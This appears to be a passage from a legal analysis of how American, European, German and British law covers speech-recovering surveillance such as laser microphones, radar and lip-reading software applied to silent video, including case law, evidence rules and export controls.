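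*Kyllo v. United States* (2001) deals with sensors aimed at a home. Federal agents pointed a thermal camera at a house from the street to look for heat from lamps used to grow marijuana. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that police conduct a search when they use technology to learn something about the inside of a home that they could otherwise learn only by going in, at least if the technology is not "in general public use". The government argued that the camera detected only heat leaving the outside of the walls. The Court replied that a powerful directional microphone also picks up only sound that has left the house. The same reasoning would cover a laser that measures the outside of a window.

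The phrase "in general public use" could become a weakness as radar sensors spread through homes and cars. It probably matters less for conversations, which *Katz* protects even from ordinary microphones. In *United States v. Denson* (2014), officers had used a handheld radar to detect someone inside a house. The appeals court warned that the device raised serious questions but upheld the search of the house on other grounds.

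Police also need a warrant to film secretly in a private office, even though the Wiretap Act does not apply. In *United States v. Torres*, a 1984 appeal, the court called secret filming in a private place an even greater intrusion than secretly recording conversations. The Ninth Circuit borrowed four of the Wiretap Act's conditions for such warrants:

- Ordinary methods of investigation have failed, are unlikely to work or are too dangerous.
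- The warrant describes the activity that police want to film and the crime it relates to.
- The filming lasts no longer than necessary, and at most 30 days without an extension.
- Police film as little as possible of anything else.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Video Surveillance*, six federal appeals courts have set standards of this kind, but they did not apply the rest of the Act. *Accountability for Domestic Silent Video Surveillance and Future Technologies*, a November 2025 law review article, points out that the Act's reporting requirements and compensation rules do not cover silent filming. The annual wiretap figures could therefore omit lip reading from silent video even if police used it. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, however, does cover silent cameras used in foreign intelligence work.

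People have much less protection on a public street. *Technological Information Gathering*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of police who put two dozen cameras in a park and have an officer watch the footage. This is not a search, because the officer could have seen the same things by standing in the park. A wiretap is a search because it reveals information that police could not otherwise have known. Lip-reading software falls between these examples, because an officer in the park could see people's lips move, but few officers could tell what they were saying.

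Two Supreme Court decisions could help someone who challenged such lip reading. *Katz* recognised that the Constitution may protect what a person "seeks to preserve as private, even in an area accessible to the public". *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week of someone's phone-location records, even though many of the movements those records reveal take place in public. Neither decision settles whether police may use software to read the lips of people on a street.

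### Stricter state laws

About a dozen American states require the consent of everyone in a private conversation before it can be recorded. In California, recording a confidential call without everyone's consent is a crime. The victim can also claim $5,000 or three times the actual loss, whichever is greater, according to the California Supreme Court's *Flanagan v. Flanagan*. Someone who secretly records a business call to analyse the typing may break California law even if the federal exception for participants applies.

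California's courts have come closer than most to addressing silent video. In *People v. Drennan* (2000), a school superintendent had hidden a camera that periodically took silent pictures of a principal's office. The California Court of Appeal overturned the superintendent's conviction for recording a confidential communication because the purpose and manner of the photography did not reveal what anyone said. Under that wording, a court could reach a different result if software recovered the words.

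Other parts of the judgment are less helpful to a victim of lip reading. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Soundless videotaping not recording under wiretap statute* quotes the court as holding that the law protects "only sound-based or symbol-based communications". The court also reasoned that silent video captures only evidence of a conversation, not the conversation itself. Lip reading undermines only the second argument. An earlier decision, *People v. Gibbons* (1989), held that a video recorder can count as a recording device under the same law.

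### European data protection and the AI Act

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about an identifiable person, however it was obtained. A transcript of what a particular person said on the street is therefore personal data, even if the words came from silent video. A company needs a legal ground for creating such a transcript and normally has to tell the people concerned. Secret lip reading of passers-by would be very hard to justify. A company must also assess the risks in writing before it monitors public places on a large scale.

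The GDPR exempts purely personal and household activities, but in *Ryneš* (2014) the EU's highest court held that the exemption did not cover a homeowner's security camera that also filmed the street. Someone who used a similar camera to lip-read strangers would have trouble relying on the exemption.

The GDPR gives biometric data extra protection when someone uses features of the face or body to identify a person. This may not cover lip-reading software, which only needs the words. Stricter rules may still apply if the words reveal someone's health or political views. Police follow a separate EU directive, which requires a basis in law and allows them to process such sensitive information only when strictly necessary.

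The EU's ePrivacy Directive also generally requires a phone app to get the user's consent before reading information from the device, unless the app needs it for a service the user has requested. Using gyroscope readings to steady a video could meet that exception, but using them to recover speech would not. The rule protects the phone's user, but the recovered voice usually belongs to the caller at the other end, who would have to rely on the GDPR.

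The EU's AI Act does not mention lip reading. Its first bans, which took effect in February 2025, include those on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools and, with exceptions, police use of live facial recognition in public places. Software that only transcribes lip movements does neither. It also does not clearly fit the Act's list of high-risk police systems, which includes lie detectors and tools for judging the reliability of evidence. The Act's biometric rules could apply if a system also used people's faces to work out who was speaking.

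### Germany's offences

National criminal law can be stricter. Under section 201 of Germany's Criminal Code, a person who records someone's private speech without permission can go to prison for up to three years. The same section bans listening to private speech with an eavesdropping device. Using a laser or radar to recover a conversation as sound fits this offence well.

Silent lip reading fits section 201 of the German Criminal Code badly, because the recording offence requires a sound recording and the other offence requires listening. German judges may not extend a criminal law by analogy to conduct outside its wording, so a prosecutor could not argue that the law covers lip reading because it is just as intrusive. Section 201a covers secretly filming people in their homes if the pictures violate their intimate privacy, but filming a conversation in the street would not usually qualify.

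In German law, Section 202b covers intercepting data from a computer's electromagnetic emissions. InjectEave, which recovers audio from radio signals leaking out of headphones, might fall under it, depending on whether the headphones count as part of a data-processing system. Recording the click of a key does not fit that part of the offence, because sound is not an electromagnetic emission.

Germany also bans possessing or selling a device that looks like another object or is hidden in an everyday one, if it is particularly suited to and intended for secret listening or filming. In 2017 Germany's telecoms regulator used an earlier version of the rule to ban Cayla, a talking doll with a microphone and a wireless connection. An ordinary phone or computer mouse would probably escape the ban, because its maker did not intend it for secret listening.

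### Surveillance powers in Britain

Britain regulates eavesdropping by officials in more detail than eavesdropping by private individuals. Unlike Germany, it has no general offence of secretly listening to a room with a device. A private eavesdropper might still break laws on data protection, harassment or computer misuse, and the victim could sue for misuse of private information.

The Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 sets two main levels of authorisation for covert surveillance by the police. A senior officer can normally authorise "directed" surveillance, which gathers private information for a particular investigation. "Intrusive" surveillance, which concerns what happens in a home or private vehicle, needs approval from a chief constable or equivalent and normally also from an independent judicial commissioner.

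A sensor outside the home counts as intrusive only if it consistently provides information as good as a device inside would. Judging by the published results for live speech, a laser or radar across the street would probably fail that test. Police might therefore need only the lower level of authorisation to use one now, and the higher level if the technology improved enough to pass.

Using a town's visible security cameras does not usually require authorisation under the Act. But if police secretly used them to follow a named suspect and read the suspect's lips, this would probably count as directed surveillance. Surveillance without authorisation is not in itself a crime, although it may breach the right to private life.

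In December 2025 the Home Office opened a consultation on new legal rules for police use of facial recognition and similar technologies. If the rules extend to software that interprets faces, they could also affect lip reading.

### Lip-reading evidence in British courts

*Regina v Luttrell; Regina v Dawson; Regina v Hamberger*, a 2004 appeal, allowed juries to hear lip-reading evidence without requiring that evidence to meet scientific standards. The court compared the judge's warning about lip reading with the warnings about eyewitnesses and people who claim to recognise a voice. The warning has to be stronger when the evidence is less reliable.

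The case concerned a human expert, whom a lawyer can question about each word. Software cannot testify about why it output "meeting" rather than "beating", so the lawyer would have to question whoever ran or developed it. The lawyer could ask about its error rate on similar footage and whether a language model supplied the disputed word.

The Court of Appeal declined to issue guidelines for lip readers, but Expert Witness recommends the draft guidelines that the court had before it. Under the draft, the expert keeps a log of early interpretations, marks uncertain passages and discloses the results of any independent tests. These requirements would be sensible for software too.

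A correct transcript may not show what the speaker meant. In 2012 a London magistrate acquitted the footballer John Terry in a case about words he had spoken to another player during a match. Two lip readers had helped the court establish some of the words, but they could not tell whether he meant them as an insult or was repeating an accusation, because there was no footage of what came before.

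Software evidence might face few formal barriers. Alghrani and Bennett, writing after the nurse Lucy Letby was convicted, argue that the rules on expert evidence in England and Wales are still permissive and do too little to test reliability. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Forensic Science Regulator Act 2021*, a guide for prosecutors, says the official forensic code does not cover every kind of forensic work.

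### Export controls

Governments also restrict exports of some listening equipment. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of more than 40 countries, agrees on a list of sensitive goods that members write into their own export laws. The list includes "laser acoustic detection equipment", sometimes called a laser microphone. The United States and the EU both list it under the code 6A005. Britain includes it in the section of the *UK export control list* (2025) for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Exporters of listed equipment generally need a licence, but the entry does not make the equipment illegal to own or use.

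The entry covers only equipment that meets five technical conditions on the laser's power, stability and wavelength and on the system's resolution and signal quality. The wavelength has to be in part of the infrared range, so the entry doesn't cover a vibrometer with a visible red laser, however well it picks up speech. It also doesn't cover high-speed cameras, radar, phone apps or lip-reading software. Other entries cover some advanced cameras and radars because of their technical performance, not because they can recover speech.

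Some national and EU rules go further. The United States separately controls exports of devices that are "primarily useful" for secret interception, the same test as in section 2512. A 2021 EU regulation lets governments control unlisted technology that is specially designed for covert surveillance through information or telecommunication systems, if it may be used for repression or serious human rights abuses. Under Commission guidance from 2024, facial-recognition tools for analysing stored video could sometimes qualify. Similar reasoning might apply to lip-reading software built for secret surveillance, but probably not to an app for patients.

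### Does no law cover lip reading of street footage?

In the EU and Britain, data protection law applies to transcripts of identifiable people, whether or not the law mentions lip reading. The description of Barrientos's article about Flock cameras states that "no law currently covers this surveillance gap", which is wrong for the EU and Britain. The claim is closer to the truth in the United States, but still too broad.

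The Wiretap Act may protect a conversation in the street if the speakers reasonably expected privacy. In *Kee v. City of Rowlett* (2001), police had hidden a microphone at a graveside, and a federal appeals court ruled against relatives who sued over the recording. The court listed factors to consider, including how loudly people spoke, how close others were and whether an eavesdropper needed technology to hear them. Two people murmuring on a bench with no one nearby would have a better claim than two people talking loudly at a bus stop, but they would still have to persuade a court that lip reading is interception.

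State privacy laws may fill part of the gap. Illinois requires private companies to get written consent before collecting scans of face geometry. Lip-reading software analyses the shape of the mouth, but it may not create the kind of scan the law covers, especially if the data cannot identify anyone. The law also exempts contractors working for state or local government, which would often protect a company that supplied cameras to the police.

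In *The Law Can't Keep Up with Flock's AI Surveillance*, Bondank (2026) argues more cautiously that the law has not caught up with Flock's cameras. That also fairly describes US law on lip reading. A search found no American bill from 2025 or 2026 that would regulate it by name. The courts may not settle the matter soon either, because people must discover that software read their lips before they can challenge it.
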